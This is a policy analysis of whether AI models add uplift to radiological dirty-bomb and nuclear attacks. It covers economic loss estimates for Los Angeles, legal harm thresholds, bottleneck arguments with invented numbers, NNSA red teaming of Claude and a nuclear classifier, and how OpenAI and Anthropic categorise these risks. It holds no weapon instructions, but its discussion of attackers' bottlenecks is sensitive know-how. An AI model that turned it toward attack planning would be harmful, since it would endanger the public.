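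Field tests remove some of this uncertainty by dispersing radioactive material under controlled conditions. Israel ran a series of them in its southern desert between 2010 and 2014. The newspaper Haaretz reported in 2015 that people involved saw no substantial danger beyond the psychological effect. This agrees with the accident record on deaths, but such tests can only measure where the radiation goes. They could not measure fear or economic loss because the desert sites had no residents or businesses.

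### Economic models

The evidence on economic loss comes from models, and the best-known estimates concern Los Angeles. In *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks on the Ports*, Rosoff and Von Winterfeldt (2007) examined 36 possible attacks on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and kept the two they judged most plausible. Even after a major release, they expected high doses only in a relatively small area, and tens or at most hundreds of cancers that would appear years later. They estimated the economic loss, including decontamination and the indirect effects of closing the ports, at tens of billions of dollars.

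Rosoff and Von Winterfeldt, who call their analysis exploratory, also estimated that such an attack would have about a 10 to 40 per cent chance of success. This is higher than the 7 per cent of recorded plots that ended in use, but it is a judgment about two selected scenarios, whereas the 7 per cent comes from a count of plots of every kind, many of which the police stopped.

Most of the loss in their model comes from the closure. USC Viterbi's *New Terrorist Study Analyzes Attacks on Ports and Power Grids* (2007), a press release from the University of Southern California (USC), puts the cost at about $20 billion for the first month, with lower monthly costs after that as ships and businesses went elsewhere. The length of the closure would depend partly on when officials declared the ports safe. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Dirty’ Bomb’s Impact Studied* (2004) reports an earlier, higher estimate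 for the same ports of $34 billion for the whole US economy. Researchers presented that estimate at a conference at CREATE, USC's terrorism research centre. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but von Winterfeldt directed CREATE, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

A later study modelled a dirty bomb in the financial district of downtown Los Angeles. CREATE reports a total cost of nearly $16 billion over ten years. Just over $1 billion of this is the initial cost of injuries, clean-up and business closures, and the rest comes from people avoiding the district afterwards. To estimate that avoidance, the researchers showed 625 people across the United States a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack. Of these, 41 per cent said they would still not consider shopping or eating in the district six months after such an attack, and workers would want 25 per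 cent more pay on average to return to their jobs there. The researchers entered these answers into an economic model as higher wages and lower prices.

About fifteen-sixteenths of the total therefore depends on what people said they would do after a hypothetical event. Most of the respondents presumably did not live in Los Angeles, so they could say they would refuse to shop there without giving anything up. Sales and hotel bookings fell at Goiânia, which shows that people do act on such fears, but Petterson followed these declines for seven months, not ten years. Shoppers who avoid downtown may also spend the same money elsewhere in the country, so the national loss could be much smaller than the regional one.

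Assumptions about how people adapt can greatly change such totals. The USC Viterbi release also describes a separate study of a two-week blackout in Los Angeles County, which put the loss at $20.5 billion if customers did nothing to adapt. The estimate was 86 per cent lower, at $2.8 billion, once the researchers allowed for responses such as making up lost production later. Contamination would be harder to work around than a blackout, since a factory cannot make up lost production while its building is closed. Even so, anyone who uses a dirty-bomb estimate ought to know how much adaptation it assumes.

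### Which estimates reach the thresholds

Whether these losses count as severe harm depends on the definition. The strictest definition considered here is in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses to manage its models' most dangerous capabilities. The framework limits "severe harm" to events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high on purpose and says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

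The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, sets a much lower bar. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that one of the most capable AI models will contribute materially, through a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, now uses the same figures. An earlier version set the threshold for human harm at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

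The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. It lists CBRN attacks and accidents among the risks that developers must assess, but lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian law and the EU code, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of serious harm, with financial thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 100.

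The port study can serve as a test case, with its tens to hundreds of latent cancers and its loss in the tens of billions of dollars:

| Document | Threshold for people | Threshold for money | Does the port estimate meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No, on either measure |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion of property damage or losses | On money, if lost trade counts; on deaths, only if more than 50 of the cancers are fatal |
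| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damaged or lost | On money, if enough of the loss counts as property; on people, if more than 50 develop cancer and cancers count |
| New York State Senate, amended RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | None | None | There is no figure to meet; the code covers radiological attacks by name |

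A nuclear explosion in a city would exceed every numerical threshold in the table on both measures. An RDD attack like the one in the port study meets no part of OpenAI's stricter test and meets the others only on certain readings. A company could therefore include radiological devices in its assessment or leave them out without changing its view of how likely an attack is or how much its model would help.

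The $1 billion threshold in the two American laws applies to damage to property and loss of property, but a closed port mainly loses trade. The headline estimate of tens of billions of dollars does not separate the two, so it does not establish that an attack would meet the threshold. The downtown study puts the total loss at $16 billion, but the initial costs are only just over $1 billion, and some of that is for injuries and business closures. On a strict reading of the laws, that attack might not qualify. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts any economic damage, but its threshold is so high that even the $34 billion estimate falls far short.

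Latent cancers raise a similar difficulty, since nobody could trace a particular case to the attack and many would appear decades later. However, the definition in the Californian law sets no time limit and concerns a risk, so a statistical forecast of cancers is arguably the right kind of evidence. The port estimate of "tens to hundreds" falls on both sides of 50 if latent cancers count, and almost certainly below 50 if they don't. The same choice arises in the 2026 trial by Gupta and colleagues, which was limited to attacks with 100 or more casualties.

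Even Goiânia, a real accident that was fully investigated, is hard to classify. Four deaths and 28 cases of burns make at most 32 people, which is below the Californian threshold, and the known losses are far below $1 billion. But Petterson reports that 64 people spent at least one night in hospital, while the IAEA reports that 20 needed hospital treatment. If a night in hospital counts as serious injury, Petterson's figures put the accident over the threshold.

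Besides enough harm, the American laws require that the model did one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California excludes risks from publicly accessible information. This exclusion affects RDDs far more than nuclear explosives, because so much knowledge about radiation is already public. A developer could accept that a dirty bomb would cost billions and still argue that its model only repeats what is in the manuals. The strength of that argument depends on whether finding and explaining the right passage counts as repeating it.

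### The objection that people choose the costs

A sceptic may object that most of these costs result from government clean-up standards and public panic rather than from the weapon itself. The Goiânia accident supports this objection. The IAEA reports that the limits for evacuation and access were about a tenth of the lowest levels recommended internationally, because of political and social pressure. It attributes the large volume of waste directly to strict limits, and comments that the economic burden of such limits is "not always warranted". The length of the closure at the ports would also depend partly on an official decision. On this view, an AI developer that counts clean-up costs is attributing to its model costs that result from a regulator's caution.

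Estimates of the harm from an RDD should include economic costs, although the objection is right that these are not fixed. The same contamination would cost less in a country with looser limits and a calmer public, so an estimate that does not state its clean-up standard is nearly meaningless. But the losses are real even when the response is overcautious. The families whose houses the authorities demolished at Goiânia lost their homes whether or not the limit was sensible, and farmers lost income on produce that was safe to eat. An attacker can foresee these reactions and may be counting on them, so the attacker should generally be held responsible for the resulting costs even if the authorities were cautious.

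One also cannot simply subtract the cost of strict rules from the estimate, because looser rules could raise other costs. The limits at Goiânia were strict because the public was frightened. Looser limits would have produced less waste, but frightened residents might have refused to go home, and buyers might have stayed away for longer. Residents judged whether their houses were safe partly by whether the clean-up workers would accept a glass of water or a cup of coffee from them. If people do not trust the limit, relaxing it may shift the cost from the government to the residents without reducing the total.

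The objection also affects some estimates less than others. Closing the Los Angeles ports would cost an estimated $20 billion in the first month, which passes $1 billion in about a day and a half. No plausible clean-up standard would let officials survey and reopen the ports that quickly, so relaxed rules could cut the total a great deal and still leave it above $1 billion, provided that lost trade is counted. The objection affects the downtown estimate much more. Without the lasting fear, that estimate falls from $16 billion to just over $1 billion, and a slightly looser clean-up standard could take it below the $1 billion threshold.

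## Why experts expect little uplift, and where the reasoning is weak

Specialists commonly expect AI to add little to the ability to carry out a radiological or nuclear attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review, rates the risk of AI widening access to nuclear and radiological weapons lower than the biological and chemical risks, because the materials are hard to acquire. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the US Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, took a similar view in 2024. In Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, she says that physically creating any of the four types of weapon "remains hard" and that studying AI more closely had left her more sanguine.

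The argument behind this expectation has four steps:

1. The basic knowledge is already public.
2. The hard parts are obtaining the material, surviving its handling and avoiding detection.
3. An AI model supplies knowledge.
4. A model therefore relaxes a constraint that was not holding the attacker back, and adds little to the chance of success.

An attacker who lacks the necessary material gains nothing from better instructions. This reasoning is valid, but its premises are stronger than they look. Information can be public without the attacker having found or understood it, and a model may help with more than knowledge. Another premise is that surviving the handling of radioactive material is separate from knowledge, although radiation protection is a large body of public knowledge.

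### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker obtains material, knows what to do with it, and avoids being stopped by the police or anyone else. If *m* is the chance of obtaining material, *k* is the chance that someone who has the material also has the knowledge, and *a* is the chance that someone with both avoids being stopped, then the chance of success is *m* × *k* × *a*. If a model raises *k* to *k′* and changes nothing else, success becomes *k′*/*k* times as likely, and the chance of success rises by *m* × *a* × (*k′* − *k*).

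All the numbers in the table below are invented. The model raises the success rate at the knowledge stage from 20 to 40 per cent. The nuclear rows differ from the radiological ones only at the material stage, where one attacker in ten thousand succeeds instead of one in ten.

| | Material | Knowledge | Avoiding interdiction | Successes per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological, without the model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 6,000 |
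| Radiological, with the model | 10% | 40% | 30% | 12,000 |
| Nuclear, without the model | 0.01% | 20% | 30% | 6 |
| Nuclear, with the model | 0.01% | 40% | 30% | 12 |

The model doubles the chance of success with either weapon, so the relative uplift is the same. The absolute uplift is 1,000 times larger for the radiological weapon, at 6,000 extra successes per million attempts (0.6 percentage points), compared with 6 per million for the nuclear one. Even perfect knowledge would add little in the nuclear case, because only 30 attackers in a million would both obtain material and avoid interdiction. The claim that a model "doubles the chance of an attack" would be true of both weapons, but readers would learn almost nothing from it without knowing the starting point.

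If the bottleneck argument is right, there should be more room for uplift in the radiological case than in the nuclear one. This fits the trial by Gupta and colleagues, who found material uplift only in the radiological part.

A tiny absolute uplift can still matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose a nuclear explosion would do 1,000 times as much harm as an RDD. Six extra nuclear successes per million attempts would add as much expected harm as 6,000 extra RDD successes per million attempts. The true ratio could be higher or lower, and the number of people who attempt each weapon also matters. The bottleneck argument therefore helps predict where a trial will find uplift, but it is less useful for deciding which weapon a company should worry about.

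The averages also hide who benefits. Of every hundred radiological plotters in the example, ninety never obtain material, so the model does not help them. The other ten see their chance of success rise from 6 to 12 per cent, ten times the absolute uplift for the group as a whole. The Islamic State was in this position in Mosul, where it had access to a cache of radioactive material that it never used. The argument that material is the bottleneck assumes that such plotters are rare. Evidence for that has to come from records of theft and source security, because no test of an AI model can supply it.

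The assumption that a model supplies only knowledge matters even more. In the radiological example, raising the chance of success at the knowledge stage by half takes the overall chance from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent, while raising it by half at all three stages takes the overall chance to about 2 per cent. At workshops on the question in 2025, experts mainly discussed whether a model could help at the other two stages.

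### What the workshops and interviews covered

In the second half of 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held meetings and consultations with AI developers and nuclear security specialists. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) reported the results for the Vienna Center in December, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, and the Forum published its own update the following month. Both organisations identify access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck. Case Lackner and Kara reason that a non-state group with the material might be able to build a crude nuclear device from information that is already public.

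Neither report concludes that AI is harmless, and the participants also asked whether a model could help an attacker get past the material bottleneck. The Forum lists three abilities that could in theory do so: combining scattered public information, planning complex attacks, and manipulating people with convincing false communications. It calls the list preliminary and expects AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones. In the worked example, help with planning and manipulation could raise an attacker's chances at the material and interdiction stages as well as at the knowledge stage. The difficulty of obtaining material is a reason to expect little uplift only if a model cannot help obtain it, and the workshops left that question open.

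Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack on a nuclear facility into target selection, planning and execution. Participants generally expected a model to help most with selection and planning, where attackers need to gather and process information. Some experts doubted that much of this help was new, because older software can also sift large amounts of data. To execute an attack on the highest-risk facilities, somebody would probably still have to get inside. Nobody ran a test at these meetings, so although the reports are good evidence of how specialists think a model might help, they are very weak evidence of how much it would.

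Case Lackner and Kara explain in a footnote why the two outcomes ranked most severe, theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage, leave out an RDD made from a civilian source. They accept that the same question arises for facilities holding high-activity radioactive materials, but confined their report to nuclear materials to keep its scope well defined. The omission therefore reflects a limit the organisers set in advance, rather than a finding by participants that civilian sources are a smaller problem. The Forum's update contains no such footnote, so a reader could easily conclude that civilian sources are less of a concern.

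Radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, have much weaker protection than nuclear material, so that reassurance would be misplaced. Nuclear operators put several independent barriers in an intruder's way, and they apply the strictest security to weapons-usable material and less to targets of lower consequence. GAO investigators bought a Category 3 quantity of radioactive material without having to get past an armed guard. The material stage is therefore easier in the cases that the workshops excluded.

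The Forum paid for the workshops and represents AI developers, who have an interest in the conclusion. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear facilities may deserve more attention than testing what models can do. Case Lackner and Kara similarly expect reducing these risks to fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. They argue that developers cannot solve the problem alone because a malicious user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. That argument holds regardless of who paid. They also describe their research as independent, and nuclear specialists regarded fissile material as the main obstacle long before chatbots existed. The funding is therefore a poor reason to reject the finding about nuclear material, though it does raise the question of why nobody paid for a similar exercise on radioactive sources. The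 two reports also draw on the same discussions, so they count as one piece of evidence.

A separate set of interviews gives some independent support. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 senior experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. They too describe acquiring enough weapons-usable material as the most significant technological barrier to a nuclear weapon. But several interviewees worried that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. Shaw and colleagues add that AI might make it easier to access tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally learn by doing the work and seldom write down.

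If that is right, the stages in the worked example are not fully separate, since better knowledge could raise the chance of obtaining material. This matters mostly for states, because only an organisation with money, equipment and trained staff could act on such knowledge. The interviewees also stressed how difficult it is to build and maintain a nuclear weapons programme. The study describes the range of answers and does not claim a consensus. It expressly excludes the question of whether AI could help attackers with little ability, who are the most relevant to RDDs.

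Callahan's office did not fill this gap either. Its 2024 report to the US president concentrated on chemical and biological threats, partly because AI was further advanced in those fields. It left radiological and nuclear threats to a separate classified report that the Department of Energy was preparing. The public case for low radiological uplift is therefore largely extrapolated from what experts have concluded about nuclear explosives.

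### Public facts still have to be found, checked and combined

The claim that the basic knowledge is public confuses what has been published with what a plotter knows. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model can reduce the time, skill and judgment a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. Case Lackner and Kara likewise think the public record on nuclear facilities is too large and too technical for most human adversaries to use without a machine's help.

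Sceptics usually reply that the comparison group still has a search engine, and an early trial supports them. According to Gupta and colleagues, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assigned red teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. However, there were only 15 teams, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

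However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, later controlled studies and benchmarks suggest that AI systems can help substantially more with developing biological and chemical weapons than the internet alone, although larger studies are needed to confirm this. These results may not apply to RDDs, because attackers have to learn different things to build them. But they show that uplift can remain even when the comparison group has a search engine.

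### What a model can know

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that models have dangerous nuclear knowledge to give. In the magazine WIRED in 2025, she criticised a classifier that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes this classifier, a program that sorts nuclear content into concerning and benign. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Khlaaf regards the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

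In an earlier paper, *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue more generally that the neural networks behind today's models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. They call the CBRN risk from such models hypothetical and think it has drawn attention away from the military use of AI for surveillance and targeting, which already endangers civilians.

Khlaaf's argument is strongest for nuclear weapon design, where the most important information is secret. It is much weaker for RDDs because much of the relevant knowledge is public and presumably in the training data. If a model is only as good as its training data, it should be better on radiation protection than on warhead design. Anyone who accepts her view of what models can know therefore has a reason to expect more uplift for RDDs than for nuclear weapons.

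The general claim about training data also now looks too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI "co-scientists", systems that assist researchers, have rediscovered unpublished scientific findings. Those systems worked with top scientists who could judge the answers, so this is far from showing that a model could work out a weapon design by itself for somebody who could not check it. But the absence of a secret from the training data is a weaker guarantee that a model cannot produce it than it was in 2024. Khlaaf and her co-authors could be wrong about this and still be right about priorities, because whether military targeting does more harm than chatbots does not depend on what a chatbot knows about radiation.

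### Errors that a model might correct or introduce

A model can correct a beginner's misunderstandings if he describes what he has in mind, which a textbook cannot do. This is probably its biggest advantage over a search engine for someone who does not know which of his mistakes matter. Most of the ideologically motivated CBRN perpetrators whose backgrounds Binder could trace had little technical ability, so a model would have many mistakes to correct.

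Small improvements in accuracy at each step can make a whole plan much more likely to be correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan has ten steps and fails if any one is wrong. A novice who gets each step right 80 per cent of the time produces a correct plan about 11 per cent of the time. If a model raises the figure for each step to 90 per cent, the plan is correct about 35 per cent of the time. A judge who compared single answers would see only a modest improvement.

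Sceptics reply that models make mistakes too, and that a novice will struggle to notice them. The 2026 safety report finds that even leading models give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates, and cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. By the same arithmetic, if bad advice lowers the novice's accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent a step, only about 3 per cent of plans are correct. Whether a model's help outweighs its errors depends on the model and the subject. The report also says that false answers have generally become less common as models have improved, so this reply has weakened over the past few years and will probably keep weakening.

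According to the 2026 report, experts are also still debating whether harmful capabilities mainly make skilled people more efficient or mainly enable novices. In the worked example, someone who already has a 90 per cent chance of success at the knowledge stage can raise it by at most a ninth, while someone who starts at 5 per cent could become up to twenty times as likely to succeed. But skilled people may have better prospects at the other two stages, so a small relative gain could still add more to their overall chance of success than a large one adds to a novice's, and a trial that recruits only novices would miss this.

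### More people may try

The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of attempts. If a model makes an attack look feasible, more people may attempt one, and the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. In the radiological example, 100 attempts lead to an expected 0.6 successful attacks without the model and 1.2 with it. If the number of attempts also doubles, the expected number rises to 2.4. Callahan was optimistic about the physical obstacles, but she expected AI to lower barriers to entry for everyone, including people who mean harm.

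This calculation assumes that the newcomers are as capable as the people who would have tried anyway. They may well be less capable, since someone previously deterred by technical difficulty is unlikely to have unusually good access to material. If each of the 100 newcomers has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining material instead of 10 per cent, they add only 0.12 expected attacks, and the total is 1.32 instead of 2.4. The bottleneck argument holds in that case, but it fails if the newcomers include people who already have access to radioactive material and had dropped the idea for lack of knowledge.

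Lack of motive may also limit the number of plots more than lack of ability does. If so, better advice would lead few additional people to attempt one. A model's candid answers about the low chance of success might even discourage some people. Databases of past plots are little help in testing this because they include so few plots that people considered and abandoned. A controlled trial can't answer the question either, because it assigns participants to write a plan and so fixes how many people try.

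## Government testing and company frameworks

Experts expect AI to add little to radiological attacks, but that expectation has to be tested on actual models. In the United States, this falls mainly to AI developers and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Both usually treat radiological and nuclear risk as one subject because one agency has the expertise and companies want a short list of categories, not because anyone has shown that AI would help equally with both weapons.

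### The executive order and the memorandum

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI, signed on 30 October 2023, treated CBRN weapons as a single class of danger. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their safety test results to the government. One criterion for such a model was that it could make designing, making, acquiring or using a CBRN weapon much easier for non-experts, and help with any one of these tasks was enough. Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security to study how people might misuse AI to create CBRN threats, and Callahan's office wrote the resulting report.

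The order was less consistent about what the Department of Energy should test. It required the department's AI evaluation tools to cover, at a minimum, a list of hazards that included nuclear, biological and chemical ones but not radiological ones.

Biden closed that gap in October 2024 with the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the department 120 days to try to develop rapid, systematic testing of whether AI models create or worsen "nuclear and radiological risks". The department was to act mainly through NNSA, in coordination with the government's AI Safety Institute and the National Security Agency. NNSA would need facilities for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations that it updated regularly, and an interface for red teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous answers out of a model. It would also need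 legal and technical arrangements for moving models, including company-owned models, into its facilities quickly and securely.

The instruction names both risks but does not require a separate result for each, so NNSA could comply with a programme devoted almost entirely to nuclear weapons. The provision for unclassified tests could have mattered a great deal for RDDs, but Biden let NNSA decide what those tests would cover.

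### What survived the change of government

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the legal basis for the reporting rule. The memorandum was a separate instruction, so revoking the order did not in itself cancel it. The memorandum's 120-day deadline fell in late February.

The testing continued after the order ended, and NNSA was still working with Anthropic in August 2025. The Department of Energy's undated *AI* page describes NNSA as leading the safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole US government. For chemical, biological and other threats, the department claims only a coordinating role. The same page describes NNSA's mission as keeping the nuclear stockpile reliable and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. The description does not mention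 radioactive sources, although NNSA also pays for security measures to protect them.

The other main body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute and part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards could hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a joint taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified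 settings.

NIST names no weapon type in the announcement. The 40 evaluations show that the government has regular access to the most capable models, but not that it has tested any of them for help with an RDD. Somebody may have done so, since CAISI tests for national security risks and NNSA covers "nuclear and radiological risk", but no public result confirms it.

### NNSA's tests of Anthropic's models

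The best-documented case is NNSA's work with Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. It did not disclose the findings because the tests were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

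It is uncertain whether the pilot covered RDDs. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios there was a national security need to test whether AI could produce outputs representing "nuclear or radiological risks". This shows that NNSA regarded both as its responsibility, but Smith was explaining why testing mattered and did not describe what the red team had asked Claude. Anthropic later said the partnership's purpose was to assess "nuclear proliferation risks", which normally means the spread of nuclear weapons and would not include dirty bombs.

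After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, and the two used it to build the classifier that Khlaaf later criticised. Anthropic reports that in a preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, though in real use it flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East. The test used more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

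The evidence that the classifier covers radiological content is thin. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) linked it to preventing the release of information that could help someone build a dirty bomb. Anthropic's own announcement does not make this claim or use the word "radiological", and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes a tool for conversations about nuclear weapons. The trade journal may have had additional information, or its reporter may have assumed that a nuclear safeguard would also cover dirty bombs. Either way, the 94.8 per cent detection rate applies to nuclear weapons queries. It could be much lower for RDDs, especially since Anthropic designed the classifier to allow ordinary discussion of nuclear medicine, which routinely involves radioactive material.

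The partnership has been in doubt since early 2026. On 27 February, after a public dispute over AI safeguards, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). A week later Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, asked what this would mean for NNSA's work with the company. An order to stop using a product need not prevent an agency from testing it, and it is unclear whether NNSA's tests of Claude continued. This uncertainty matters for radiological risk because Anthropic's published evaluations concentrate on other weapons.

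### How OpenAI changed its categories

OpenAI has explained its choices more fully than most developers. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) made CBRN one of four risk categories it tracked for every major model, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI kept the four separate because abilities in different fields may improve at different rates, so a rise in any one should trigger action by itself. It also said that separate categories let it bring in the right specialists and design safeguards for each danger.

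All three reasons would also support separating radiological from nuclear risk. A model may get better at explaining radiation protection without improving at weapon design, and the two subjects require different specialists. OpenAI said it grouped certain risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep its list fairly short. That is sensible for a small team, but it isn't evidence that the risks rise together.

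Read literally, OpenAI's 2023 wording meant that a model could have reached the "High" level by helping with a dirty bomb alone. The level applied to any model that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create "a CBRN threat", and OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that remained at that level after safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this system. It now tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, based partly on a framework from Meta. Biological and chemical capabilities remained a tracked category. "Nuclear and Radiological" became a research category, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as an area that could pose a risk of severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for research categories, whereas for tracked categories it measures each major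 model and prepares safeguards in advance. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they refuse.

Almost all the reasons OpenAI gives for the move concern nuclear weapons. The expertise needed to make one work is extensive and classified, fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI calls radiological weapons a "related but distinct" risk and says its nuclear work will inform its work on them. It puts nuclear research first because a nuclear attack would probably be much more severe. It does not explain which of the five criteria a radiological weapon fails.

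Applied separately to the two weapons, the criteria give different answers:

| OpenAI's criterion | Nuclear explosive | RDD |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could enable severe harm by an identifiable route | Yes, though a model cannot supply fissile material | Doubtful, because OpenAI sets "severe harm" so high |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Not fully, outside a classified setting | Largely, since much of the knowledge is public |
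| Severe: a plausible attack would cause severe harm | Yes | Probably not, on published estimates |
| Net new: the attacker could not do it with the tools of about 2021 | Yes, for a non-state group | Unclear; a few plotters managed it without AI, but a model might enable less able ones |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Yes | Partly; clean-up is possible but slow, and much of the cost builds up over time |

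The main reason nuclear explosives do not qualify for tracking is that the risk is hard to measure, while for RDDs it is that the harm is not severe enough. A good classified test could therefore qualify nuclear weapons but would not help qualify RDDs. A lower harm threshold could qualify RDDs, but nuclear weapon design would remain as hard to test. OpenAI puts both in one category and explains only its reasoning on nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell what would change its mind about RDDs.

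Priority should depend on expected harm, which depends on an attack's severity and on how much a model would raise its likelihood. OpenAI is right that a nuclear explosion would be far worse than a dirty bomb, but nobody knows which weapon deserves more attention once likelihood is included, and finding out would require testing models on both.

### OpenAI's 2026 framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework again lists CBRN as a single named risk. OpenAI's definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and every stage from designing a weapon to using it.

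The three tiers that put the definition into practice are narrower than the definition itself. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating "known biological or chemical threats". Tier 3 concerns new biological agents or other highly dangerous new threats, and the automation of biological work from start to finish. A model that helped a novice build an RDD would go beyond the minor assistance in Tier 1 but would not meet the description of Tier 2. Under the 2023 wording, it would have reached the second-highest of four levels.

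OpenAI presents its reasons as applying to "nuclear and radiological threats" but then repeats its 2025 points about nuclear weapons, none of which describes an obstacle to an RDD. The company says it is still developing threat models for both, so the tiers may change. In the current text, however, it names radiological risk in the definition but hardly mentions it when setting its levels.

### Anthropic and the other developers

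Anthropic has narrowed its weapons categories as well. Its 2025 policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under a new version of the policy, has no nuclear or radiological category. Two of the report's four categories cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The other two cover the automation of research and AI models that sabotage the organisations using them.

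Anthropic explains how it chooses which threats to evaluate, but not why it left out RDDs and nuclear explosives. It gives priority to threats that are both very damaging and likely, and to those where AI clearly adds something that other technology does not. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. Judging by past plots, RDDs fit the lower-priority description well. Nuclear explosives are harder to leave out on these grounds because their potential damage is enormous, so a different reason must apply to them. Anthropic may have left nuclear questions to NNSA.

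The weapons evaluations in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, each have a section on chemical and biological evaluations but list none on nuclear or radiological evaluations. Such tests may still have taken place, since the earlier NNSA tests also produced no public results. But readers of the two cards cannot learn from the weapons evaluations whether either model would help someone build a dirty bomb.

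Anthropic may address radiological risk elsewhere. It says that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers its duties under Californian law and the EU Code of Practice. The EU code names radiological attacks, so a company that follows it has to address them. But a compliance document describes how a company intends to assess a risk, and outsiders would normally look for the result in a system card.

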